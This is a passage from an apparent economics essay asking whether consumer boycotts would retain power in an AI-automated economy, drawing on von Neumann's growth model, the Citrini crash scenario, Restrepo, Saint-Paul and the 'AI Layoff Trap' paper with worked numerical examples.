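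In *The Accumulation of Capital*, Rosa Luxemburg instead pointed out that Tugan-Baranovsky's only proof was a table of figures adapted from Marx, which could be extended indefinitely on paper. She was right that arithmetic cannot show what real owners will do, but it can show whether an economy without consumers is possible.

### Growth without customers

In a 1937 paper, the mathematician John von Neumann modeled an economy in which industries use up goods to make more goods, and everything left over goes back into production. Workers appear only as a cost, since the food they need is an input like fuel. He found the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow and showed that it equals the rate of profit.

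A small example with two goods shows how this works. Suppose machines do all the work and these are the only inputs:

| To make one tonne of | Coal used up | Iron used up |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 0.2 tonnes | 0.3 tonnes |
| Iron | 0.6 tonnes | 0.5 tonnes |

An economy that starts the year with 100 tonnes each of coal and iron can make 125 tonnes of each. The coal industry uses 25 tonnes of coal and 37.5 tonnes of iron, and the iron industry uses the remaining 75 tonnes of coal and 62.5 tonnes of iron. If the owners reinvest everything, the economy grows by 25% a year.

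The companies also make money. If coal sells for $100 a tonne and iron for $200, a tonne of coal takes $80 of inputs and a tonne of iron takes $160, so both industries earn a 25% profit. All their customers are coal and iron companies buying inputs for next year.

If people take 10 tonnes of each good for every 100 that the economy had at the start of the year, growth drops to 15%. After ten years, the economy that feeds people has about 405 tonnes of each good, while the economy that reinvests everything has about 931. A consumer strike in the slower economy would raise its growth rate from 15% to 25%, which a state competing with a foreign rival might welcome.

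The example leaves out shortages of land, ore and sites for power stations. It also leaves out companies' mistakes about what other companies will want, which was Tugan-Baranovsky's own explanation for economic crises. And it requires someone to choose, every year, a larger economy next year over a better life now. But it is enough to answer Reuther's question about who will buy the cars. An economy can sell all its output at a profit without any consumers, if it stops making consumer goods such as cars.

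### Would demand collapse on the way?

An economy that now sells mostly to households could still break down before it could run without their spending. This possibility briefly frightened investors on Wall Street in February 2026, when Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The report, which the firm called "a scenario, not a prediction", is written as a memo from June 2028. By then, AI agents have replaced large numbers of office workers, who have stopped spending. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) reports that, in the scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak.

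Citrini calls the cause "Ghost GDP", which Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) explains as output that appears in the national accounts but does not circulate through the people who used to earn it. IBM's shares fell about 13% on the Monday after Citrini's memo came out. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The fall shows that investors found the story plausible, which is weak evidence that it is true.

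Economists were more skeptical. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal, which *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described as a lesson in macroeconomic fundamentals. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?*, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, answered the title question with a flat no. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any work people do.

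Cowen argues that AI would create new things that people badly wanted to buy. Prices would also fall, so the money people already held would buy more, which economists call a Pigou effect. The Federal Reserve could add more money. Above all, he relies on Say's law, the principle that producing something generates enough income to buy it. The income from AI has to go to somebody, and whoever gets it will spend or invest it. He does not claim that everyone would be happy with the result.

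Say's law is about how much the economy spends in total, regardless of who does the spending, so it would also hold in the coal and iron economy. Cowen goes further and argues that prices must end up low enough for most people to buy a lot. "Otherwise, where do you think all the AI revenue is coming from?" he asks. That revenue could come from other companies, as most of Anthropic's already does. The Pigou effect he invokes also helps only people with savings. Falling prices make a mortgage harder for a laid-off worker to repay.

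Citrini and Cowen may both be partly right, because they describe different periods. A worker's wages stop the day she loses her job, but prices, interest rates and investment plans take months or years to adjust. A restaurant chain that loses its customers cannot turn its kitchens into chip factories. Demand could therefore slump during a fast transition, even if it would be plentiful later in an automated economy.

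The amount of spending that others would have to replace also matters. American households account for about 68% of spending, so if they cut back by a tenth, everyone else has to spend about 21% more to make up for it. If households accounted for only 10%, the same cut would require everyone else to spend about 1% more.

The idle capacity in such a slump should make a consumer strike more powerful, but the people with the most reason to strike would have the least money to withhold. Owners might even want to give them money to spend, although no single company gains much by doing so. *The AI Layoff Trap* and a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul bear on whether owners would do this.

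### Wages that stay put while the economy grows

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo considers the long run, assuming that AI can do all useful work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes essential work, which the economy cannot grow without, such as producing energy, from work that could stay at the same level as the economy grows, such as hospitality or the arts. Under these assumptions, machines eventually take part in all the essential work, and people may keep some of the rest.

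Human work still has a price in this economy because it saves computing power that could do something else. No employer will pay a worker more than the computing power needed to replace her would cost. If H is the computing power it would take to do everything that people can do, and Q is the computing power that machines already have, the limit on labour's share of income is:

**labour share ≤ H ÷ (Q + H)**

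Suppose H is 100 and each unit of computing power produces one unit of output. In the simplest case, in which machines can profitably do every kind of work, the labour share equals its limit:

| Machines' computing power (Q) | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Workers here earn the same amount throughout while the economy grows fifty-fold. Restrepo calculates that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But he thinks labour's share of income could fall almost to zero. Some estimates put the long-run limit on computing capacity at 10^54 operations a second, while all human brains together perform perhaps 10^28.

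Restrepo's model has two routes to this future. If computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and total wages rise along the way. If computing power is plentiful and companies are waiting for better software, each breakthrough can suddenly wipe out a whole occupation's pay advantage. The second route looks more like Citrini's scenario, but the model could not produce Citrini's slump because it assumes competitive markets in which everyone finds work and everything sells. It is a guide to where the economy might settle, but is of little use for predicting how rough the transition could be.

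Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed". The same could be true if we stopped buying things. In the last row of the table, people who lived only on their wages could withhold at most 1% of all spending, even if they all bought nothing.

People who received some of the income from computing power would have more spending to withhold. Restrepo mentions a universal income and public ownership of computing power as ways to spread that income.

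### Machines as customers

If people bought only 1% of output, the other 99% would need another buyer. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, an essay the blogger Ralph Mao published in July 2025, before the argument over Citrini, suggests that AI could be that buyer. National accounts record the chips and electricity that AI uses as business investment or inputs, not consumption. Mao argues that they could take over the role household consumption plays now, with automated companies selling mainly to each other.

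Mao has to explain why no economy has kept growing through investment alone. The Soviet Union and, more recently, China grew quickly for a time by investing heavily, but growth slowed when the investments stopped paying off. He argues that consumption has mattered because it makes people more productive. Cars, for example, helped other industries by moving people around, and people then used their time to invent more things. If AI does the inventing, supplying it with what it needs would produce the same benefits, and investment could keep paying off.

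Mao does not test this loose reading of history. Carmakers invested because customers paid for cars, not because cars made those customers more inventive. His conclusion is better supported, since output in Restrepo's model also grows as fast as computing power, with no increase in human work or spending. If AI also does scientific research, output grows even faster.

Mao lists signs that the change has begun: high unemployment and low inflation while GDP grows well, a falling household share of GDP, and rising profits from sales to other businesses and from smaller payrolls. Most of these signs were absent in the United States in late 2026. The economy was at what the Federal Reserve regards as full employment, inflation was above target, and consumption's share of GDP was high. Profits had grown faster than pay, but the labour share began falling long before companies could replace workers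 with AI.

### Falling behind without getting poorer

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for cases where people stay comfortable but their share of the economy shrinks. This happens quickly in the coal and iron example. If households take a steady 10 tonnes of each good a year, their share of output falls from 8% in the first year to under 2% in the tenth and about 0.2% in the twentieth.

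Kulveit and colleagues list boycotts among the ways people deliberately steer the economy, along with strikes, donations and choosing where to work. They expect boycotts to weaken because consumers will have comparatively fewer resources. How much this matters depends on what the boycotters want. Suppose a company sells $100 million a year to households and $100 million to other companies. Years later, its household sales have grown to $150 million, but they are only 1% of its $15 billion total.

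Households can now threaten to withhold more money than before, so a boycott over a $12 million safety improvement would be more likely to succeed than it used to be, provided nobody else would buy the goods. A demand for 5% of the company's revenue would be less likely to succeed. It would once have cost the company $10 million a year, far less than losing its household customers, but it would now cost $750 million, five times what those customers spend. Relative disempowerment could therefore leave people able to win small improvements from the companies that serve them, but not a share of the economy's growth.

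The paper also describes absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even their basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and companies might stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on. Boycotts would then be useless, since people would have nothing to give up except necessities.

Restrepo's guarantee about wages does not rule this out, because it assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. He acknowledges that if land and energy were also scarce, a zone without AI would have to compete for them, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of both. He also notes that wages and rents together would still rise, which would benefit landowners.

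### What AI investment adds to demand now

Machines already compete with households for some goods. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that data centres had pushed up the prices of what they use, such as memory chips, which are also used in laptops.

The economist Jason Furman estimates that Americans are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he used the Federal Reserve's model to compare the actual economy with one in which such spending had stayed on its earlier trend. He finds that by the third quarter of 2026 the extra spending came to 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only 0.3% because about three-quarters of it went on imports, which add nothing to American output.

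The rise in share prices that came with the AI boom roughly doubled that effect, to 0.6%. If both the building boom and the share price gains disappeared, growth in the same model would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. That would fall well short of a recession, although Furman warns that this is just one model.

Household spending is still about 27 times as large as spending on data centres. The gap will narrow if the buildout continues. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year, which would be larger relative to the economy than the railway boom. If household spending stayed at its current share of GDP, it would still be almost nineteen times as large as that investment.

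AI investment gives investors more to gain from households spending less. When an economy is already at full employment, extra spending on data centres leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which Furman points out holds back housing. Private investment other than data centres, computers and communications equipment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. If households spent less, interest rates could fall, which would make data centres cheaper to finance. This would help the companies building them offset the loss of customers.

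### How much of the spending belongs to the rich

The household total also doesn't show who does the spending. A consumer strike would probably not include the richest households, which own most of the shares in the companies the strikers want to hurt. If the rich account for most consumption, everybody else has less to withhold.

Estimates of the richest tenth's share of US consumer spending differ by a factor of two. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics produced a widely repeated figure of 49.2%, which Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) reported. He later lowered this estimate after better accounting for taxes. *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich, 2026) compares the Moody's estimates with two government series.

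| Estimate | Richest tenth's share of spending | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's, original, mid-2025 | 49.2% | Subtracts estimated saving from income |
| Moody's, revised, 2025 | 45.8% | The same, with a correction for taxes |
| Prototype government series, 2023 | 25.7% | Adjusts the survey to match the national accounts |
| Consumer Expenditure Surveys, 2024 | 22.9% | Asks households what they spent |

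The Moody's figure is almost certainly too high. Antoine Levy, an economist at Berkeley, notes that most estimates give the richest tenth only 30% to 37% of income after taxes and benefits (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Since rich people save more of their income than others do, their share of spending should be lower still. The surveys probably put the share too low, because the rich are reluctant to answer them and people forget some of what they buy. Zandi himself says he "wouldn’t die on the hill" of 45%, but he insists that the share has risen a lot over 30 years. The prototype series, however, shows hardly any change since 2000.

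The other 90% of households spend the equivalent of about 37% of GDP by the Moody's figure, or about 52% by the survey's. Either way, the economy would fall into a deep slump if they could withhold much of this spending, but a good deal of it goes on rent, food and other necessities.

Rich households might also help a consumer strike unintentionally by spending less. Zandi links their spending to share prices, and Fortune (2026) reports his concern that this makes the economy precarious. If a strike alarmed investors and share prices fell, shareholders could feel poorer and buy less, adding to the targeted companies' losses.

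### Why data centres still depend on people

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, but it still depends indirectly on households because those businesses have customers of their own. A bank that pays for AI to process mortgages needs people to take out mortgages. Karl Kautsky, a German Marxist whom Luxemburg quotes against Tugan-Baranovsky, made the same point using the example of a shirt. Hundreds of companies might share in making it, from cotton growers to the makers of steam engines. Most of them don't sell to the people who wear shirts, but they would all lose business if people stopped buying shirts.

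Current sales cannot justify how much is being built either. Carollo and colleagues attribute the building to expected future demand as well as present demand, and find that most firms use AI very little or not at all. Wachter and Wachter calculate in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. Much of that profit would have to come from selling to companies that sell to the public, since there is not yet a large automated economy to sell to.

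Lenders strengthen this dependence. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet expect to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that this is more than their operations bring in, so for the first time they need outside money. Lenders want to know who will pay for the computing power, and for now a convincing answer has to include customers who serve households. An owner who could pay for new machines out of profits from other automated companies would not have to convince a lender, and neither would a state that wanted the computing power for itself.

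## Would owners pay to keep their customers?

Owners who still depend on household customers might pay to keep them, for example by supporting a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional state payment to everyone. Reich hopes that AI's leaders will recognise this need themselves. The public would then benefit from being needed as buyers without having to organise a boycott. In two economic models, owners lose some customers to automation but still have strong reasons not to pay. Once people had no wages at all, owners as a group could not profit from customers whose money came from the owners.

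### A ladder of needs

Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, builds his model on people's habit of buying necessities before luxuries. In the model, everyone buys goods in the same order, one unit of each, until their money runs out. A poor person might stop after bread, rent and clothes, while a richer one goes on to restaurant meals and foreign holidays.

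Each good can be made in two ways. Anyone can use the old method, which takes c_O hours of unskilled work per unit. A single owner controls the modern method, which takes fewer hours, c_N, but also needs a fixed staff of skilled workers. That staff costs the same however many customers the factory serves, so the modern method is profitable only if enough people can afford the good. The owner sets the price at c_O, just low enough to keep the old producers out.

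In the model, AI replaces the skilled workers. This saves the owners money, but those workers were also the owners' middle-class customers. Everyone now has the same income, an unskilled wage l plus any basic income. Makers of necessities still sell to the whole population, at a lower cost than before, while makers of goods higher up the ladder lose all their ordinary customers.

The government can tax profits at a rate τ and share the money equally. Each person can then afford this many goods:

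**range of goods = l ÷ [c_O(1 − τ) + c_N τ]**

Let l and c_O both be 1, and c_N be 0.5. With no tax, people can afford a range of 1. A 50% tax raises the range to 1.33. Some of the increase comes from feedback. People spend the basic income on new goods, the makers of those goods earn profits, and the tax on those profits raises the basic income again.

| Owners | Profit with no tax | Profit after a 50% tax |
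|---|---|---|
| Makers of goods that people can afford on wages alone | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Makers of goods that people can afford only with the basic income | 0 | 0.08 |
| All owners | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Profits before tax rise by a third, from 0.5 to 0.67, but owners pay half of those profits in tax and end up 0.17 worse off. Their loss equals the cost of making 0.33 more goods at 0.5 each. The tax money returns to the owners as sales, but the work used to make the extra goods can no longer produce anything for the owners themselves.

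### Which owners get their way

Saint-Paul assumes that the owners hold all political power, to ask whether they would redistribute money out of self-interest. This overstates their power in any democracy, though Krugman (2026) warns in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* that AI is arriving in a society with extreme inequality of wealth and political power.

If a single owner decides, he chooses the lowest tax at which everyone can afford his product. The maker of the last good in the example, at 1.33, would choose 50% and earn 0.25 per unit instead of nothing. A baker whose bread people can already afford would choose zero. A luxury maker may prefer to block AI, so that skilled workers keep their salaries, if the state cannot collect enough tax to make his product affordable. If the state can collect enough, Saint-Paul finds that he generally prefers AI with a basic income, because giving people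 money costs him less than employing them in jobs that AI could do.

Competitive lobbying gives a different result. Each owner offers a politician a payment for each possible tax rate, and the politician picks the rate with the highest total payment. In the example, makers of necessities would pay up to 0.25 to stop the 50% tax, while makers of luxuries would pay at most 0.08 to get it. The makers of necessities win, and the basic income falls to zero. Other numbers would give the same result, because any tax in this model lowers the owners' total profit, so its opponents can always outbid its supporters.

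Public pressure can change this. If owners expect high redistribution whatever they do, makers of necessities may pay to block AI, while makers of luxuries may welcome it because the basic income will bring them customers. Workers also gain from redistribution, so they and the luxury makers are natural allies. But workers would contribute to that alliance through votes or protests, since threatening to stop buying luxuries they cannot yet afford would add nothing.

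### Why companies lay off each other's customers

Saint-Paul's owners disagree because they sell different things. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) finds a conflict even among identical companies that can all see demand falling. Each company keeps the whole saving from its own layoffs but bears only part of the resulting loss of sales.

Suppose ten equal companies pay each worker $100 a day, and AI can do the same job for $30. A laid-off worker recovers 30% of her pay through another job or benefits, so she loses $70 a day. She would have spent half of that on the ten companies' products. Laying her off therefore saves her employer $70 a day and costs the industry $35 in sales, but only $3.50 of that loss falls on her employer.

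Fitting AI into a business also costs money, and some jobs are harder to automate than others. In this example, the cost rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $100 a day for the hardest. Each company automates until that cost cancels out its remaining gain:

**share of jobs automated = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k**

Here s is the saving from automating a job and ℓ is the sales the whole industry loses as a result, both as a share of the wage. N is the number of companies, and k measures how quickly the cost of fitting in AI rises. With s at 0.7, ℓ at 0.35, N at 10 and k at 1, each company automates 66.5% of its jobs. If the ten companies acted together, they would take the whole loss of sales into account and automate only 35%.

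Companies and workers would both be better off if the companies automated less. Compared with no automation, stopping at 35% would raise profits by about $6.10 a day for each original job, while automating 66.5% raises them by only about $1.20. Workers' total income would fall to 76% of its original level at 35% automation, but it falls to 53% at 66.5%. Competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would stop at 35%, two companies would go to 52.5%, and a very large number of companies would approach 70%.

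An agreement to limit automation would be hard to keep. A company that broke it by raising its automation to 66.5% would gain about $5 a day per job, while its nine rivals together would lose about $10. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that rivals cannot easily check how much work a company has automated, and that punishing the company later would not undo its investment.

A basic income would raise every company's sales, but replacing a worker would still save $70 and cost the employer $3.50 in sales, so automation would stay at 66.5%. An ordinary tax on profits would not change that either. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated job, set at $31.50 a day in this example, to charge the company for the sales its rivals lose. That would reduce automation to 35%.

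Companies would not fund their customers voluntarily either. If one of the ten companies gave its workers an extra dollar of its profit, the workers would spend 50 cents of it in the industry, and the company would get back 5 cents. Even if all ten did the same, they would get back only half of what they gave away.

When Henry Ford more than doubled his workers' basic pay to $5 a day in 1914, he gained mainly because they stopped leaving so often. In 1913, he had needed to hire several people a year to keep each job filled. He supposedly raised pay so that workers could buy his cars, but those sales could not have covered the raise. It was worth about $800 a year to a full-time worker, and a Model T cost about $500, so Ford would have lost money even if every worker had bought a new car each year and the cars had cost nothing to make. A company without workers would have no turnover to reduce,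 so it would not have Ford's reason to raise anyone's income.

The model covers one industry, so it probably exaggerates the loss of demand in a whole economy, where money that leaves one industry can become sales in another. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it understates the loss, since layoffs in one industry also cut spending in all the others. They do test what happens if owners spend some of their profits in the same industry. In the ten-company example, if owners spent half, automation would fall only from 66.5% to 63.6%.

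Companies are willing to automate quickly. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. A clear sign of the trap would be mass layoffs alongside falling profits, but American profits have been growing faster than pay.

### What happens when the wages are gone

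People in Saint-Paul's model always have an unskilled wage to spend. If that wage falls to a tenth of its original level in the example, the range of goods they can afford with a 50% tax on profits falls from 1.33 to 0.13, and the owners' profit falls from 0.33 to 0.03. If the wage is zero, people buy nothing, however high the tax.

This is partly because the model's goods still require unskilled work. In a fully automated economy, machines could make the goods, but customers would still need money. Suppose the government pays people a first basic income of $100, and they spend it on goods that cost $50 to make. Even if the government taxes away the sellers' entire $50 profit, the next basic income is only $50, and the one after that is $25. To keep the payments going, the government would have to tax something else, such as the owners' wealth or the income from machines that serve other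 companies.

That money would come from owners too, so owners as a group would be paying for their own sales. Paying workers is different, as an example Marx uses against the economist Thomas Malthus in *Theories of Surplus Value* helps to explain. Owners pay workers 100 thaler, a German coin, to make goods that the owners price at 110 thaler. The workers' wages buy back ten-elevenths of the goods, and the owners keep the rest. The owners profit because the workers have made more than they can buy.

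Now suppose machines make the same goods and the owners give people 100 thaler as a basic income. When people spend it, the owners get their 100 thaler back but have lost ten-elevenths of the goods. They would be better off keeping both the money and the goods, or using the machines for something else.

Malthus's critics made similar objections to his claim that producers needed customers who produced nothing themselves. In 1821, an anonymous pamphleteer asked whether Malthus would advise a man who lacked customers to pay somebody to take his goods. Robert Hamilton, a Scottish mathematician, used a robbery to criticize the idea that taxes do no harm because the state spends them. In his example, quoted in Center for Economic Liberty's *the state and taxation* (2013), a robber takes a merchant's money and tells him he has lost nothing, since the robber will spend it on the merchant's goods.

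An individual owner can still gain at another's expense. Suppose the government taxes the owner of a computing company $100 and gives the money to people who spend it all at a supermarket, on goods that cost $20 to supply. The supermarket's owner gains $80, and the two owners together lose $20. Someone who owned equal shares in both companies would lose too.

American food stamps, which help poor people buy food, are one such transfer. Since 1973, Congress has regularly funded them in the same law as farm subsidies, which unites lawmakers from cities and farming areas in support of both. Food producers and retailers gain sales, while taxpayers in general bear the cost. Under full automation, even makers of necessities would need such payments to have any customers, so they would no longer have Saint-Paul's reason to oppose redistribution. But if lobbying worked as in his model, the computing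 company would pay up to $100 to prevent the tax, while the supermarket could offer at most $80 to support it.

The layoff trap also changes as AI gets cheaper. If AI were free to use but still costly to install, the ten companies acting together would automate 65% of jobs instead of 35%. If it were free to install as well, they would automate everything, because replacing a worker would save them $100 a day and cost only $35 in sales. The companies' shared interest in keeping customers who earn wages is therefore strongest while AI is expensive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also note that if wages fell towards the cost of AI, companies would have little reason to replace anyone, but workers would have little money to spend.

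### Could a basic income rescue demand?

Owners have a better reason to support payments to the public during a temporary slump. Idle machines cost little to use, and extra sales could save indebted companies from bankruptcy. In the kind of slump that Citrini imagined and Cowen thought unlikely, a basic income could keep companies in business while they changed what they made.

The American government did something similar in the pandemic. It borrowed to send most adults up to $3,200 in three payments during 2020 and 2021, and company profits reached a record in 2021. The economy was also reopening and interest rates were very low, so the payments do not explain the whole rise. But companies received much of the money immediately, and ordinary people would help repay the debt, because most tax revenue comes from their work and spending.

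Under full automation, people without wages or property could not help repay the government's debt. Owners might have higher sales for a few years, but they would eventually have to pay the taxes that repaid the debt or accept that their loans to the government would lose value.

Countries would face a similar problem to companies. If owners in one country funded a basic income, people would spend some of it on imports, and foreign owners would gain without contributing. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that owners would also have an incentive to move their capital abroad unless governments acted together. Even if a basic income strongly supported demand at first, its effect could fade if it were fixed in money terms, because it would shrink relative to the economy. If total income grew by 10% a year, the payment's share of it would halve in just over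 seven years.

### Other reasons to pay

Fear of unrest can lead rulers to share money even when they do not need customers. In early 2011, as protests brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending, including housing, benefits and new government jobs. He did this to prevent unrest, not to support consumer demand. Owners in an automated economy might pay for the same reason, but probably only until machines could keep order more cheaply.

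Owners might also pay out of generosity. The economist Laurence Kotlikoff doubts this. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, he argues that older generations in rich countries show little concern for younger ones, since they leave them government debt and environmental damage. But his evidence concerns sacrifices that people notice, and owners in a very productive economy might hardly notice the cost of a basic income.

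Some owners want to run a company that everyone uses, even if it makes them no richer. Saint-Paul adds this to his model by giving each owner a fixed benefit, v, from staying in business. In the earlier example, the owners' combined benefit becomes:

**total benefit to owners = l − (c_N − v) × range of goods**

Redistribution still makes owners worse off as a group if v is less than the production cost of 0.5. Makers of luxuries may then pay enough to block AI, but they will not win a basic income. But if machines cut the production cost to 0.05, owners as a group would gain from having more customers even if v were only 0.1.

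This motive could give people some power, because an owner who wanted a large public would lose part of it if people refused his product. It would be strongest among owners of things like entertainment and social media, who may enjoy their cultural influence. But an owner could also seek status by building the largest data centre or sending the most machines into space, and he would not need the public for either.

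Large markets might also help owners get things they want for themselves. A new drug could cost $1 billion to develop, or $1 million each for a thousand owners. Ten million other patients could cover the whole cost by paying $100 each. But if that money came from a tax on the owners, the owners would still pay the $1 billion, plus the cost of making ten million more treatments.

A larger wealthy class could share such costs without the public. According to Dollars & Sense's *The Plutonomy—AI Edition—and the Coming Crisis* (2026), Citigroup strategists used "plutonomy" for an economy driven by the spending of a rich minority, in which most households hardly matter as consumers. AI could also reduce the need for large markets by lowering fixed costs. In Saint-Paul's model, AI replaces the skilled staff whose salaries made large markets necessary.

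Owners would find the public harder to replace where they needed something from it other than money. Testing a drug for rare side effects can require thousands of patients, and a social network needs people who post on it. People could hurt an owner by refusing to take part, even if the owner gave away the treatment and the accounts, at least until machines could provide the same information or company.

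## Under what arrangements would not buying still work?

In a fully automated economy, people could hurt the government by not buying if the government depended on taxing their spending and could not cut off their income. Most proposals for sharing the wealth from AI would not create both conditions. Proposals that made people owners of the machines would give them better ways to apply pressure than refusing to buy.

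### The same refusal in four economies

The table compares four hypothetical economies that each produce 100 units of output a year, and in which households cut their usual spending by 20% to protest against the government. The figures are illustrative, though those for the wage economy are close to current US figures. The last column includes only the tax lost on the missing purchases, not any later effects on jobs, profits or prices.

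| Economy | Where households get their money | Usual spending | Spending withheld | Tax lost at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage economy | Mainly work | 68 | 13.6 | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |
| Basic-income economy, fully automated | The government, which taxes computing power | 20 | 4 | None |
| Consumption-tax economy, fully automated | Mainly property | 60 | 12 | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| Shareholder economy, fully automated | Dividends from widely owned companies | 60 | 12 | None, if the government taxes profits |

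In the wage economy, the government loses 1 unit, which it can replace by borrowing, and companies lose 12.6 units of sales. If nobody else bought those goods, the government could lose about 3 more units in taxes on wages and profits.

In the basic-income economy, the government loses no revenue because it does not tax purchases. The strike also frees machines, so the government can order 4 units of something else without pushing up prices.

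In the consumption-tax economy, the government loses 4 of its 25 units of revenue, or 16%. That probably overstates the strikers' power. Households there spend 60 units, more than the government could hand out, so they must live mainly on income from property. If rich owners who stayed out of the strike did half of the spending, the loss would shrink to 2 units, or 8%.

The government could also make up the loss by raising the tax from a third of what people spend to about 42%, or by putting a 10% tax on the 40 units of output that households do not buy. If it had its own currency, it could create 4 units of new money, because the strikers would have left goods worth 8 units before tax unbought. A consumption tax therefore gives people the most leverage over a government that cannot create money, such as a city or a country that uses the euro.

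In the shareholder economy, companies pay 60 units to the citizens who own them, spend 25 on new machines and pay 15 in tax. Refusing to buy is a poor way for citizens to exert pressure there, because any profit the companies lost would come out of the citizens' own dividends.

Households spend the same amount in the consumption-tax and shareholder economies, but when they stop buying, the government loses 4 units at once in the consumption-tax economy and loses none in the shareholder economy. The amount people buy is therefore a poor measure of their power. Their power depends more on what the government taxes, who else can use the output they refuse, and whether anyone can cut off their income.

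### What happens to money that people do not spend

People who refuse to spend a basic income keep the money and can spend it later. In the basic-income economy, the strikers save 4 units a year, so after five years they have 20, as much as the whole country's basic income for a year. If they spent all 20 in the sixth year, on top of their usual purchases, they would try to buy 40 units from industries that had shrunk to making 16.

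The savings would therefore let people threaten a sudden rush to buy, the opposite of a boycott. This could embarrass a government that had promised stable prices or had committed the machines to other projects. But it would mostly harm the shoppers, who would find higher prices or empty shelves. The government could also let inflation shrink the savings in advance. If prices rose 10% a year and the savings earned no interest, five years of savings would buy about 17 units instead of 20.

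People on a consumption strike could lose their savings if the government cancelled their money or inflation destroyed its value. Both happened to Soviet citizens, who had saved a great deal by the late 1980s because there was so little to buy. In January 1991 the government gave them three days to exchange their 50- and 100-rouble notes and limited how much each person could exchange. A year later Russia freed most prices, and inflation of about 2,500% in 1992 wiped out nearly all of what people had left.

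A government that expected a consumer strike could put an expiry date on basic income payments. In 2020, South Korea gave households relief payments that they had to spend by the end of August, although its aim was to help shops through the pandemic. American states cancel food stamps that have gone unused for about nine months. If a basic income expired every month, any money people refused to spend would go back to the government.

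People who live on transfer income could not outlast a government that was free to stop their payments. Suppose a woman receives $2,000 a month, needs $1,000 of it for food and rent, and saves $400 a month by joining the strike. After a year she has $4,800. If the government then stops her payments, her savings will cover food and rent for less than five months. Both sides normally lose something in a war of attrition, but here the government would save $2,000 a month.

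Citizens could keep up a boycott for longer if they depended less on the government. A town with its own solar panels and farm robots could feed itself through a long dispute. But most of its bargaining power would then come from owning the panels and robots, and the boycott itself would add little.

### What owners can withhold

Suppose the government of the shareholder economy took over all the shares and paid people the same 60 units as a basic income. People would buy the same goods from the same companies, which would depend on their purchases as much as before. But if people refused 12 units of goods, the government could use the freed machines for itself and cut their payments. When citizens owned the companies, the government would have had to pay them for that output.

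Shareholders can press a company by voting on what it does, by selling their shares or by refusing to pay for new machines. The last could also hurt the government. If the 25 units of yearly investment made the economy grow by 10% a year, tax revenue would rise from 15 units to about 24 in five years. If shareholders voted to take those 25 units as dividends instead, revenue would stay near 15. The government could invest more itself, but it would have to pay for that out of its own budget.

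*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares votes with boycotts and share sales. In its model, a polluting company can prevent harm worth h by spending d on cleaner technology, so the change benefits society when h is larger than d. Some people are selfish, while others value a dollar of benefit to strangers as much as λ dollars for themselves.

Suppose h is $30 million, d is $10 million, and a million people own equal shares in the company. The change costs each shareholder $10 and leaves society $20 million better off. A shareholder whose λ is one in a million values that gain at $20, which is more than her $10 cost, so she votes for it. If most shareholders care about others at least this much, the change passes.

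A boycott demands much more of the people who take part. It has to reduce the company's value enough that managers prefer the cleaner technology, and selfish customers weaken it by buying more as the price falls. In the model, nobody boycotts unless the most public-spirited consumers are willing to bear most of the clean-up cost themselves. A boycott can also push a company into a change that costs more than the harm it prevents.

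If most shareholders are purely selfish, a boycott by the minority can achieve more than voting, because the majority will reject anything that lowers their profits. But even selfish shareholders would vote for some of the demands that people might make in an automated economy, such as bigger dividends.

Broccardo and colleagues also assume that companies must obey shareholder votes, but most votes on American shareholder proposals are only advisory. Majorities supported 20% of environmental and social proposals in 2021, up from 3% in 2016, but support has fallen sharply since. Selling shares gives shareholders even less influence, because they give up their votes and, according to a review that Broccardo and colleagues cite, selling has little or no lasting effect on the price of publicly traded shares.

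### Giving everyone shares

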